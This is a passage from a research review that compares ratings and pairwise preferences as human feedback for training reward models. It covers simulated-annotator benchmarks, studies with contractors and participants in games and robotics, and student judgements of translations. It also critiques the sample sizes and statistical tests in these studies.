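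The p-values for final return look too small for five runs. On Walker-walk, R4 beat QPA by 110 points, with a published p-value of 0.005. The standard deviations in the table and five runs per method give a p-value of about 0.4. The published value would be consistent with about 50 independent observations per method, so the test may have counted several episodes from each run separately. Episodes from one run are not independent, because they share a policy and a reward model. If the standard deviations reflect the spread between runs, R4 again clearly beats all four methods only on Humanoid-stand when the test uses five runs per method.

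The overall pattern is more convincing than the individual tests. R4 had a higher average return than every preference method on all six tasks, often by a wide margin.

### Was the comparison fair?

Counting labels favoured the preference methods, since they learned from twice as many clips as R4. Other differences may have favoured R4.

The feedback schedule probably explains little of R4's lead. R4 collects more ratings early in training than later, whereas the other methods spread their questions evenly. When Kharyal and colleagues ran the other methods with R4's schedule, they performed the same or worse. Lee and colleagues had also found in B-Pref that asking more questions early did not improve PEBBLE much on most tasks.

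R4 also selects clips differently, taking a third of them from the 30% of recent trajectories with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. Half the time, it shows the stretch of the trajectory that the reward model scores highest. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on three tasks without the schedule or this selection rule. It did about as well on two of them, but on the third it needed at least one of the two features. The preference methods kept their own selection rules throughout, so the test leaves open whether R4's rule would have helped them too.

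The simulated ratings were unusually well suited to the tasks. On Walker-walk, where returns go up to 1,000, eight of the 16 starting classes covered returns below 100, which helps to tell poor early attempts apart. On Humanoid-stand, the lowest threshold was 0.01. A person might also rate early clips more finely, but would not know where to set such thresholds. The simulated preferences were equally unrealistic, because the simulated annotator could order any two clips whose returns differed at all.

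The preference methods may also not have performed at their best. They used default settings, and QPA finished behind PEBBLE on three of the six tasks, although Hu and colleagues had found QPA ahead on every task they tested. The label budget or length of training may have suited some methods better than others.

Performance depended heavily on the algorithm. RbRL learns from ratings, as R4 does, but it performed worse than all three preference methods on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. On Walker-walk, the gap between R4 and RbRL was six times the gap between R4 and QPA. Rose and colleagues found that RbRL is very sensitive to its settings, which may explain some of its failures.

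Kharyal and colleagues also compared the R4 and RbRL losses on fixed sets of rated trajectories, which removes differences in schedule and selection. On Half Cheetah, the average return was 3,638 with the R4 loss and 1,746 with the RbRL loss. The gain in learning speed was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the gain in final return was not (p = 0.067). R4 also did better on two simpler tasks. Choosing the right loss for ratings thus seems to matter at least as much as choosing between ratings and preferences.

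### Ratings and preferences in ten environments

Metz and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with six simulated robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They sampled 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from agents at 20 stages of training, and repeated this to make five datasets per environment. They trained reward models on these datasets before training agents on the learned rewards. Most results are averages over five runs.

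Besides ratings from 1 to 10 and preferences, they tested four other kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
- preferences between two such groups

No feedback format performed best in every environment. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat preferences across the environments, and Metz and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior. Descriptions usually performed best, but the simulated annotator that gave them scored each group with its true average reward, which would be difficult to obtain from a person. On the Swimmer and Ant robots, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the environment reward.

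Two details of the setup may have favoured preferences. The researchers left out pairs whose returns differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which removed the hardest comparisons. They also used ensembles of reward models for every format. In an earlier Half Cheetah trial, with four runs and feedback on single steps, ensembles had raised the returns from preferences to the level reached with the environment reward but lowered the returns from ratings.

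The datasets were also much larger than one person would normally label. In a test with smaller random subsets and three runs per size, results from preferences held up relatively well, while results from ratings dropped noticeably. This matters for non-expert annotators, who usually provide hundreds of labels rather than thousands. Metz and colleagues caution that they set the rating bins using the full dataset, so the smaller subsets do not properly represent a small study.

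### Is the same noise equally severe?

Metz and colleagues add noise to both ratings and preferences, using a single parameter, $\beta$, to set the amount. For ratings, they draw a new value from a normal distribution centred on the true rating, with a standard deviation of $10\beta$, cut off at 1 and 10. For preferences, they add noise to each clip's return in the same way, with a standard deviation of $\beta$ times the range of returns. They pick the clip with the higher noisy return, so the noise reverses the preference more often when the two true returns are close.

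The tested settings of $\beta$ range from mild to extreme. If returns are spread evenly over their range, $\beta = 0.1$ moves a typical rating by about one step and reverses roughly one in ten preferences between random clips. At $\beta = 0.5$, about 40% of preferences are wrong, and the annotator picks the worst clip over the best one 22% of the time.

More noise lowered the correlation between learned and environment reward, and the drop was larger for both ratings and preferences than for descriptions. Metz and colleagues show the size of these drops only in graphs. The agents' returns often held up surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes raised them. The researchers suggest that noise blurs the distinctions between similar clips and so makes the model learn mainly from the clear ones. Each noise level had only three runs, so some of the improvements could be due to chance.

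The same $\beta$ affects preferences more severely than ratings. In this design, the annotator in effect scores both clips with separate errors and subtracts, so the noise enters a preference twice. By the earlier calculation for close pairs and equal numbers of answers, such preferences produce a squared error 57% higher than the scores would. But the workers in the Mechanical Turk experiment by Shah and colleagues compared more accurately than their scores implied, most clearly for distances. The simulation cannot reproduce that advantage because it derives each preference from two noisy scores.

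Other simplifications work in favour of preferences. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate human error in comparisons, because people also misclick or misunderstand clear pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the simulation would almost never produce such an error for a pair at opposite ends of the range. Removing the closest pairs also removed many that noise would have reversed. It is not known how far these effects offset each other, so comparing the formats at equal values of $\beta$ cannot show which tolerates human error better. That would require measuring both error rates in the same people and setting the noise separately for each format.

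### Why correlation is a poor guide to the policy

Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well a learned reward correlated with the environment reward and how well the resulting policy performed. On the Ant robot, the learned rewards correlated highly with the environment reward, yet the agents performed worse than the expert agents. On the Humanoid, the correlations were lower than on the other robots, but some agents came close to expert performance.

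One reason a high correlation on test clips may not lead to good behaviour is that the clips may not include the behaviour the reward model scores highest. Suppose a model is accurate for all ordinary running but gives a very high reward to an odd crouch that is rare in the data. Its correlation on the test clips will be high, but the agent may still learn to crouch. Metz and colleagues note that their reward functions are well defined only for behaviour similar to that in the dataset.

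A reward model can also lead the agent to better behaviour even when its rewards correlate weakly with the environment reward. The demonstration model learned to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour, but it had no direct information about which of two middling clips was better, so its rewards did not follow the environment reward closely. An agent that maximises those rewards is still pushed towards expert behaviour, which may be enough on the Humanoid.

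Kharyal and colleagues obtained a similar result with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. On Cheetah-run, PEBBLE's reward function scored 0.88 and R4's 0.60, even though R4's agents earned 748 points and PEBBLE's 464. On Humanoid-stand and Walker-walk, R4 had both the best alignment and the highest return. Kharyal and colleagues calculated the coefficient on training trajectories, which differed between methods. An agent that never learns to stand produces only poor attempts, and these may be harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones.

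### Combining several kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues also trained agents on the average reward from all six kinds of feedback, after putting the rewards on a common scale. A second version gave more weight to the reward models that were more certain about a given state and action. On Half Cheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker, it did no better than the average of the six, and sometimes did worse.

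Adding a weak source may explain part of this. In the earlier Half Cheetah trial, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Combinations with corrections, the weakest type in that trial, did less well. Using ratings and preferences together could therefore help, but averaging in every available signal is risky. On a real task, the weak signal would also be hard to identify, because there is no environment reward to check against.

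### Simulated annotators that make mistakes

Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to test preference methods against several kinds of imperfect annotator. The general rule gives the probability that the annotator prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$, each $H$ steps long:

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i}}{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i} + e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^j}}$$

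In this formula, $\beta$ measures how reliably the annotator picks the clip with the higher return, so here a larger value means fewer errors. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the annotator pays more attention to the end of the clip. B-Pref changes one feature at a time:

| Annotator | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$, so it errs more often on close pairs |
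| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and never errs by its own standard |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the returns are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both returns are low |

The Myopic annotator weights the end of a clip very heavily. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last. The annotator would therefore prefer a robot that stumbles early and recovers to one that runs well and stumbles at the end.

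The Equal and Skip annotators use a threshold that rises as the agent improves:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. For clips of 50 steps, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average return of 500, the threshold is 2.5. The Equal annotator then calls a tie if two clips differ by less than 2.5, and the Skip annotator gives no answer if neither clip reaches 2.5.

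Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip annotators, which never give a wrong answer, but often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc annotators. Wrong labels therefore harm performance more than missing ones, which supports letting people skip pairs they cannot judge.

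The Stoc annotator's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the environment reward by ten would not change the task, but it would increase a reward difference of 1 between the two options in a pair to 10. The annotator's error rate on that pair would fall from 27% to almost zero. Results with this annotator are therefore hard to compare between tasks.

### Tests of noise in ratings

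B-Pref covers only preferences. Later work has kept its simulated annotators. For example, *RIME* (2024), a preference method designed for noisy labels, uses the same Oracle, Equal and Mistake rules. Tests of noise in ratings are newer and fewer, and they do not follow a shared standard.

The earlier result that R4 tolerates far more altered ratings than RbRL comes from a single task, balancing a double pendulum, where both methods reach similar final returns without noise. Each altered rating moved by only one class. An annotator who picks a rating at the wrong end of the scale, or who consistently rates fast movement too highly, would be a harder test. The experiment did not include a preference method, so it cannot show whether ratings or preferences withstand errors better.

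Luu and colleagues collected their ratings from Gemini, so the errors came from an AI model misreading the scene rather than from a formula. They argue that such models often prefer one clip in a pair even when both fail or both succeed, and that rating each clip separately avoids this. Their rating method outperformed earlier methods of getting rewards from these models, but it also included their remedies for rare classes and wrong labels, so the gain does not come from the rating format alone.

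### Human faults that the simulations omit

Most of these simulated annotators make each error independently, so more labels help, because errors in one direction tend to offset errors in the other. But a person who mistakes frantic movement for speed may do so in every clip, and the reward model will learn to reward frantic movement. Of the B-Pref annotators, only the Myopic one has a consistent bias, and it concerns when things happen in a clip, not what the annotator sees.

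The simulated annotators also have access to the reward itself, including parts that people cannot see, such as the effort in a robot's joints. None gets tired or learns during the session. Each run has a single annotator, so the data contain no disagreement between annotators. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any single fault in B-Pref may not match real human behaviour, and they suggest combining several.

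Drifting standards are the most important omission when comparing ratings with side-by-side preferences, because they affect ratings much more. They would be easy to simulate by raising the thresholds for "neutral" and "good" with the agent's average return, as B-Pref already does with its threshold for ties. An agent trained on such ratings might do worse than one trained on preferences, even if the two would have done equally well with error-free feedback.

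## Results with non-expert people in games and simulated robotics

Real annotators can do worse than simulated ones because they make mistakes or misunderstand the task, but they can also do better by rewarding useful behaviour that the environment reward ignores. Both happened when researchers trained agents on contractors' preferences. Few researchers have collected ratings and preferences from the same people. The most direct comparison had 20 participants, and researchers could use the environment reward to score the results of only 14 of them.

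### Contractors and preferences

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors exactly what to look for. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to decide close cases by the height of the centre. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright mattered most. In the Reacher task, where a robot arm should touch a dot, they were to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance throughout over one that was close for part of the clip and far away for the rest.

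Contractors also had to ignore anything outside the clip. If a game character had died before the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play, but they were always to count a death shown in the clip as bad. Without such rules, annotators would judge these cases differently. These non-experts were well briefed, and people with vaguer instructions would probably agree less with the environment reward.

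A simulated robotics run used 700 preferences, and an Atari run used 5,500. Contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair, and each run took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Five hours cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

With 700 preferences, agents on the simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as those trained on the environment reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they did significantly better. In most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

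These figures are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the results with simulated feedback average five runs on the robots and three in the games. An author supplied the labels for the Reacher and the Half Cheetah, so contractors taught only six of the eight robots.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels fell short in the games because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others labelling the same run, or worked at an uneven pace. The system is meant to request fewer labels as training goes on, but contractors signed up for time slots, so a burst of labels could cover a narrow range of behaviour and leave other stages with almost none. Progress on the Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not follow the schedule. Ratings would not avoid any of these problems, and might even make disagreement worse, because contractors could also differ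 in how strictly they used the scale.

### When annotators disagree with the score

Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning to label clips from nine Atari games. Their agents first learned from recordings of an expert player, so the contractors did not have to teach them from scratch. The longer runs with human labels used 6,800 preferences, about nine hours of work at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour.

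Human labels did better than simulated ones in only one game, Beam Rider, and clearly worse in three. The table lists these games together with the most unusual results from the 2017 experiments:

| Task | Study | Result with human labels | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Christiano and colleagues | Better than simulated labels | Contractors favoured standing upright, as instructed |
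| Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | Better than training on the game score | Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing cars |
| Q\*bert | Christiano and colleagues | Agent never beat the first level | Short clips may be confusing |
| Beam Rider | Ibarz and colleagues | Better than simulated labels | Contractors probably rewarded useful intermediate steps |
| Pong, Breakout | Ibarz and colleagues | Clearly worse than simulated labels | Contractors valued hitting the ball above scoring |
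| Montezuma's Revenge | Ibarz and colleagues | Clearly worse than simulated labels | Contractors punished deaths, and wrong labels do unusual harm in this game |

Contractors can help a great deal when an untrained agent rarely earns any reward. In Enduro, a car driving at random seldom passes another, so the agent has little chance to discover what earns points. Contractors preferred clips in which the car came closer to passing, which gave the agent a signal to learn from.

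The same habit of rewarding intermediate steps caused some of the failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues also found that contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The agent then got stuck repeating that behaviour without making progress.

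When a contractor judges a clip worse because it shows a death, the label counts as an error because the game's score ignores deaths, not because the contractor was careless. Ratings would probably not have helped, since the same contractor would presumably have rated those clips "bad".

Some disagreements were harmless. In Q\*bert, the contractors' preferences did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip. The learned reward therefore missed fine differences in score over 25 steps, but it tracked the score well over 1,000 steps. Coarse ratings may lose less information than expected, because people sometimes miss fine distinctions even when they compare two clips directly.

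When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to simulated labels at the rates they had seen in people, performance fell substantially in only one game, Montezuma's Revenge. People with reinforcement learning experience also make mistakes. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year of such experience had an error rate of 12.8% when they compared clips in pairs and 10.8% when they used an interface for comparing groups of clips.

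The contractors in the Atari study also labelled new clips less often than the simulated annotator, about once every 12 rounds of training rather than after every round. As a result, the reward model trained on human labels was usually less up to date with the agent's behaviour. Each human setting again had only one run, compared with three for simulated labels.

### Ratings and preferences from the same people

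White and colleagues had 20 people use both formats. Seven taught the Cheetah to run, seven taught the snake-like Swimmer to move forward, and six taught the Hopper to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes giving ratings on a two-class scale and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. After each session, the agent continued training without new labels until it had taken 4 million steps.

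Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on preferences, or better. Average returns were similar on the Cheetah and higher with ratings on the Swimmer. For the backflip, the researchers compared videos of the best policy from each format. Both policies had learned to flip, and the researchers thought the one trained on ratings looked more like a proper backflip. They do not mention hiding which video came from which format, and the best of six runs is weak evidence about a typical run.

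One Cheetah run with ratings failed, ending with a return below −10. All the other Cheetah runs ended above zero, usually above 20. A negative return means the robot went backwards, or barely moved while incurring the penalty for effort.

White and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task. But the participant whose rating run failed also taught the Cheetah with preferences, and that run ended above zero. Someone who had misunderstood the goal would probably have failed at both, unless they worked it out between sessions. The participant might have mixed up the rating keys, or the training run might have gone badly. One run per person and format is not enough to tell these explanations apart, though a few test clips with known answers could have identified a confused rater.

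### How much the comparison can show

The researchers report no significance test, and seven participants per task is a small sample for one. A simple test would count which format worked better for each person. If the formats were equally good, one or the other would still win for at least six of the seven people in about one study out of eight, so only a result of seven out of seven would be significant at the usual 5% level.

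The failed run also has a large effect on an average of seven runs. If six runs ended at 20 and one at −10, the average would be below 16. White and colleagues therefore also compared the three most successful participants on each task, and ratings then did consistently better.

That analysis is unreliable because the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and removing one failed run does not require removing four of the seven people. It also favours whichever format has more variable results. If returns are normally distributed, the best three of seven average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose both formats have an average return of 20, but the standard deviation is 12 for ratings and 6 for preferences. The top three would then average about 30 with ratings and 25 with preferences. On the Cheetah, the failed run used ratings, so this bias may have favoured ratings.

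Other features of the design put ratings at a disadvantage. Both methods used the network structures and settings that Christiano and colleagues had chosen for preferences. One author's small test on the Cheetah suggests that participants might also have produced better agents with a longer rating scale.

The preference method had few labels, because participants gave only about 260 preferences on average in 30 minutes, while Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each robot. The result therefore applies to a short session with one beginner. It may not hold over several hours of labelling, when a rater's standards have more time to drift and the rater can give enough comparisons for a preference method.

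### Experts and non-experts

One of the authors also taught the Cheetah and the Swimmer, spending equal time on ratings and preferences. The author's agents did better than the participants' in both formats, and the author's ratings worked better than the author's preferences.

Each of these four results comes from a single run. If the author were no better at labelling than a typical participant, each run would have roughly an even chance of beating the participants' average, so all four would do so about 6% of the time. The author therefore probably had an advantage, but its cause is unclear. The author knew the task, had practice with the interface and understood what the algorithm needed, and any of these could have helped.

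The author's runs are weaker evidence that ratings are better than preferences, because they compare the two formats only twice, once for each robot, and the author knew which format was in use.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, looked at expertise in a study that collected only preferences. Their method first trains the reward model to give random behaviour a reward of zero, then learns from human preferences. Of the 16 participants, 12 had a background in AI or machine learning. Seven people gave 40 preferences each to teach a pendulum to swing up and balance, and 12 gave 48 each for a task with a pole on a moving cart. Three people did both tasks.

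Average final returns did not differ significantly between participants with and without a computer science background. On the cart task, the averages were 614 for those with the background and 649 for those without. On the pendulum task they were 642 and 328, but with 95% margins of 238 and 408. Only three of the 16 participants came from outside computer science, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

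On the cart task, people's preferences worked about as well as simulated ones. The instructions may have contributed to this, because their clear rules left participants little to decide for themselves, as with the 2017 contractors. Muslimani and Taylor told participants that the clip in which the pole swung higher was better, even if both clips were poor, and that a pole spinning rapidly in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved.

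### Speed and footage

The participants of White and colleagues gave ratings considerably faster than preferences. The table adds some figures that follow from their average speeds:

| | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per minute | 14.03 | 8.7 |
| Labels in 30 minutes | 421 | 261 |
| Seconds per label | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Clips watched per minute | 14.03 | 17.4 |
| Seconds per clip | 4.3 | 3.4 |

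Giving a preference took about 60% longer than giving a rating, but it covered two clips instead of one. Participants who gave preferences therefore watched about a quarter more footage in the same time.

The exception was the Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, so participants watched slightly fewer clips when giving preferences. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of very similar clips. This fits the earlier finding that people make more errors on such pairs, and suggests that comparing them also takes longer.

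The extra labels may explain why ratings did well in this study. Each label carries at most one bit, so participants could provide up to 14 bits a minute with ratings and 8.7 with preferences. But ratings carry less information when most clips get the same rating. If 90% of clips are rated "bad", each rating carries only 0.47 bits on average, or 6.6 bits a minute. Ratings lose their advantage by this measure once about 85% of clips fall into one class, which can easily happen early in training.

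Preferences can be faster than this. Contractors in the 2017 experiments needed 3 to 5 seconds per preference, close to the 4.3 seconds per rating here, and Ibarz and colleagues assume 4.8 seconds per preference. The contractors could practise over hundreds or thousands of labels, while the participants of White and colleagues had half an hour. Practice might also make raters faster, but the contractor studies did not collect ratings. On Mechanical Turk, comparison tasks took less time than scoring tasks, so the speed advantage of ratings may depend on the material, the scale and the interface.

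### Which format people find easier

After each session, participants answered a questionnaire about how demanding the work was, how hard they had to try, how successful they felt, and how insecure or discouraged they were. At the end, they compared the two formats directly. They found giving preferences more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, and thought they had done the task better with ratings.

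This is evidence against the common belief that comparing is easier than rating, but the scale had only two steps. Deciding whether a clip is "good" or "bad" probably takes less effort than choosing a number from 1 to 10. White and colleagues again give no significance tests for the answers. People's feelings of success may also be a poor measure of the agent they trained, because they cannot see how their labels affect the reward model.

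Participants liked ratings and pairwise preferences equally well, although they found preferences harder. One participant liked giving preferences more because it was more challenging. This could matter in a long labelling job, where boredom may cause as many errors as difficulty, but the study's 30-minute sessions were too short to test this.

### Participants who chose their own rating scale

In the R4 user study, Kharyal and colleagues let people choose how many rating classes to use. Eight people took part, seven in the Reacher task and six in a Hopper task where the robot should hop forward. They rated a fixed collection of clips and could replay any clip or skip those they were unsure about.

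Six of the eight had a background in machine learning, reinforcement learning or AI, and a seventh had one in another area of computing, so the study provides little evidence about people with no knowledge of learning algorithms. The eight also received a detailed description of good and bad behaviour. For the Hopper, falling immediately was worst, standing briefly before falling was better, one hop was better still, and several hops without a fall were best.

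Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging more than six on both tasks. People who are free to choose evidently want more than the two classes that White and colleagues provided. But the same number meant different things on different participants' scales. A 3 is near the top of a four-class scale but near the bottom of a twelve-class scale, so pooling ratings from several people would require converting them to a common scale.

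Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate reward models for each person. They drew 100 of each participant's ratings at random for each task and used them to train both R4 and RbRL, with five reward models and five agents per person. The table gives the average final environment returns and their standard deviations:

| Task | Participants | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
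| Reacher | 7 | −27.65 ± 6.71 | −44.62 ± 5.62 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.0055 |

Both methods learned from the same people's ratings, so the gap must come from the algorithms. White and colleagues used RbRL to represent ratings in their comparison with preferences, so a better algorithm might have given ratings a larger advantage. However, the R4 participants used at least four classes, and RbRL tends to do worse with long scales, so the gap between R4 and RbRL might be smaller with two classes.

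R4's result on the Reacher is less impressive when compared with the human-rated clips it learned from. Each clip was a complete episode, and their average environment return was −13.27. Agents trained with R4 ended well below that, at about −28, and RbRL agents did about as badly as the worst clip. The participants' errors are probably not the main cause, since R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings.

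In the Hopper task, a clip's length was a clue to its quality. Clips lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, so short clips were usually bad. A reward model that gave every step the same positive reward would therefore rank many clips correctly, and an agent trained on it would learn to stay upright. The researchers chose the 200-step limit because 50 steps had proved too short for judging the Hopper's behaviour.

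Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns. Kharyal and colleagues think this shows that people care about things the environment reward does not measure. Inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and the researchers would need people to rate the same clips twice to tell the two explanations apart.

The participants did not find the work hard. Their overall workload averaged 2.05 on a standard survey scored from 1 to 7. They rated mental demand and effort at 2.29 each, and their own success at 4.86. But the researchers added the survey after the first three participants had finished, so at most five people answered it.

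Judging by the returns, R4 can learn more from human ratings than RbRL can. The study did not collect preferences, so it did not test how either method would compare with a preference method given the same people and the same hour of work. Participants might have found comparisons even easier than ratings, and their preferences might have produced better agents.

### How often researchers test on people

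Muslimani and Taylor also reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. They found the studies through Google searches and citations of well-known papers, and excluded work on language models, purely theoretical work and papers published only as preprints. They report that fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors.

Of the 45 studies in the published list, 22 had outside participants. One study seems to be listed twice, once with 40 human participants and once with none, so the true share may be exactly half. Only 41% of the 22 included non-experts, which is about nine studies, or a fifth of the whole sample. Reported participant numbers range from 4 to 143.

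None of the original papers on PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, the three preference methods that R4 outperformed in simulation, included outside participants. Human tests of R4 against these methods would therefore also need to establish how well the preference methods themselves work with people.

Some newer studies show human annotators the environment reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots and could also see each clip's total reward, which was displayed to help with difficult pairs. That number may have partly influenced their choices, so their preferences are poor evidence of how well people judge clips by sight.

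Studies that include both formats are rare in robotics too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people gave feedback to a learning robot. It lists only two of them under both preferences and ratings. Half of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

The reviewers' own virtual-reality experiment suggests that comparisons of ratings and preferences should also hold constant whether people are prompted for feedback. Participants gave positive or negative feedback on how a robot moved around them. Their feedback matched how safe they had felt more closely when they chose the moment to give it than when the system prompted them. If a study prompts people for preferences but lets them volunteer ratings, an effect of timing could look like an effect of format.

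*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, is one of the two studies that used both ratings and preferences. People taught a real robot a new movement, either by giving single attempts a star rating or by saying which of two attempts they preferred. Each format had its own optimisation algorithm, so a difference in how well the robot learned could come from the algorithm as well as the feedback.

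## Results for text, where there is no environment reward

Researchers who train simulated robots on human judgements can score the result against a hidden reward formula. Translations and chatbot answers have no such formula, so researchers use reference texts, fresh human judgements or benchmarks to evaluate language systems trained this way. Each of these is a weaker check than a known reward.

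### What stands in for the hidden reward

A reference translation is one a person wrote in advance. BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100, measures how many short word sequences a system's translation shares with the reference. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the edits needed to turn the system's translation into the reference, so lower is better. The reference resembles the environment reward in that annotators need never see it. But Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) point out in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* that a sentence usually has many correct translations. If the reference is "They postponed the meeting until Monday", then "They put the meeting off to Monday" loses points even though it is correct.

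Researchers can also ask people to judge the finished system, or set some human labels aside for testing. The test then has the same weaknesses as the training data, and for many prompts people don't agree on a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per item on open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 graded preferences. Reward model scores correlated less strongly with the average human judgement where annotators disagreed, and also where answers were of similar quality. The second drop is partly statistical, since removing the extreme cases from a dataset lowers almost any correlation. The disagreement is the more serious problem, because most datasets have only about three annotators per item, too few to tell a mistake from a difference in taste.

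Benchmarks are the third substitute. RewardBench, for example, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model scores a point when it ranks the better one higher. For some prompts, GPT-4 decided which answer was better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares its reward model with a leading rival on six parts of the benchmark's hardest category. Its model was at most 2.2 points behind on the three parts where humans chose the better answer, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the three where GPT-4 did. The rival had trained partly on GPT-4's judgements, so its lead may reflect agreement with GPT-4's preferences more than an ability to identify better answers.

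### Students judging translations

Kreutzer and colleagues studied ratings and preferences from annotation through to policy training. Their policy was a German-English translation system trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text, and they wanted to improve its translations of TED talks.

The researchers used two systems to translate sentences from the talks and kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed clearly in how well they matched the reference. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students compared the pairs, choosing the better translation or "no preference". To measure how consistent each student was, the researchers showed 100 of the pairs a second time to the students comparing pairs, and the 200 translations in them a second time to the students giving ratings.

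The students had only a few sentences of instructions and never saw a reference translation. They were not professional translators, but all were fluent or native speakers of both languages, and fluency is the main skill the task requires. The result therefore applies only to non-experts who are fluent in both languages. The choice of pairs also left out many of the close calls that make comparisons hard.

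The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Labels | Agreement between students | Average self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised, 8 most consistent students | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Ratings, standardised, without the most disputed translations | 0.324 | 0.385 |
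| Preferences | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Preferences, 5 most consistent students | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Preferences, without the most disputed pairs | 0.352 | 0.572 |

Agreement between students was low and almost identical in the two formats. Standardising the ratings raised their agreement significantly. Standardising means subtracting each student's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of that student's ratings. If both students' ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a 3 from a strict student who averages 2 and a 5 from a generous one who averages 4 both become +1. Standardised ratings had the highest agreement of the three unfiltered sets, but it was not significantly higher than the agreement for preferences.

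Students who compared translations agreed with themselves more often than students who rated them, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.16). The gap was 0.11, and with groups this small it would have had to be about 0.15 to reach significance. The study therefore does not rule out a real advantage for preferences.

### What filtering changed

The researchers then dropped the students with the lowest self-agreement. The cut-off was 0.49 for ratings, which left 8 of 16 students, and 0.66 for preferences, which left 5 of 14. Agreement between the remaining students rose to 0.506 for ratings and 0.391 for preferences. These two figures don't compare the formats fairly, because the researchers picked a different cut-off for each after collecting the data.

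Removing the most disputed items, while keeping at least 70% of all items, raised agreement more for preferences (from 0.239 to 0.352) than for standardised ratings (from 0.282 to 0.324). Unreliable ratings seem to have come mainly from certain students, and unreliable preferences from certain pairs.

The students' comments fit this. They found it hard to compare two similar or similarly bad translations. When rating, they struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, especially in a long sentence with a few serious mistakes. One of the most disputed translations, "Find out how you would survive," is perfect English but leaves out the second sentence of the German original. Students found comparison easier than rating, giving the tasks average scores of 5.69 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). White and colleagues found the opposite with robot clips,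 which were rated on a scale with only two steps.

### From judgements to a better translator

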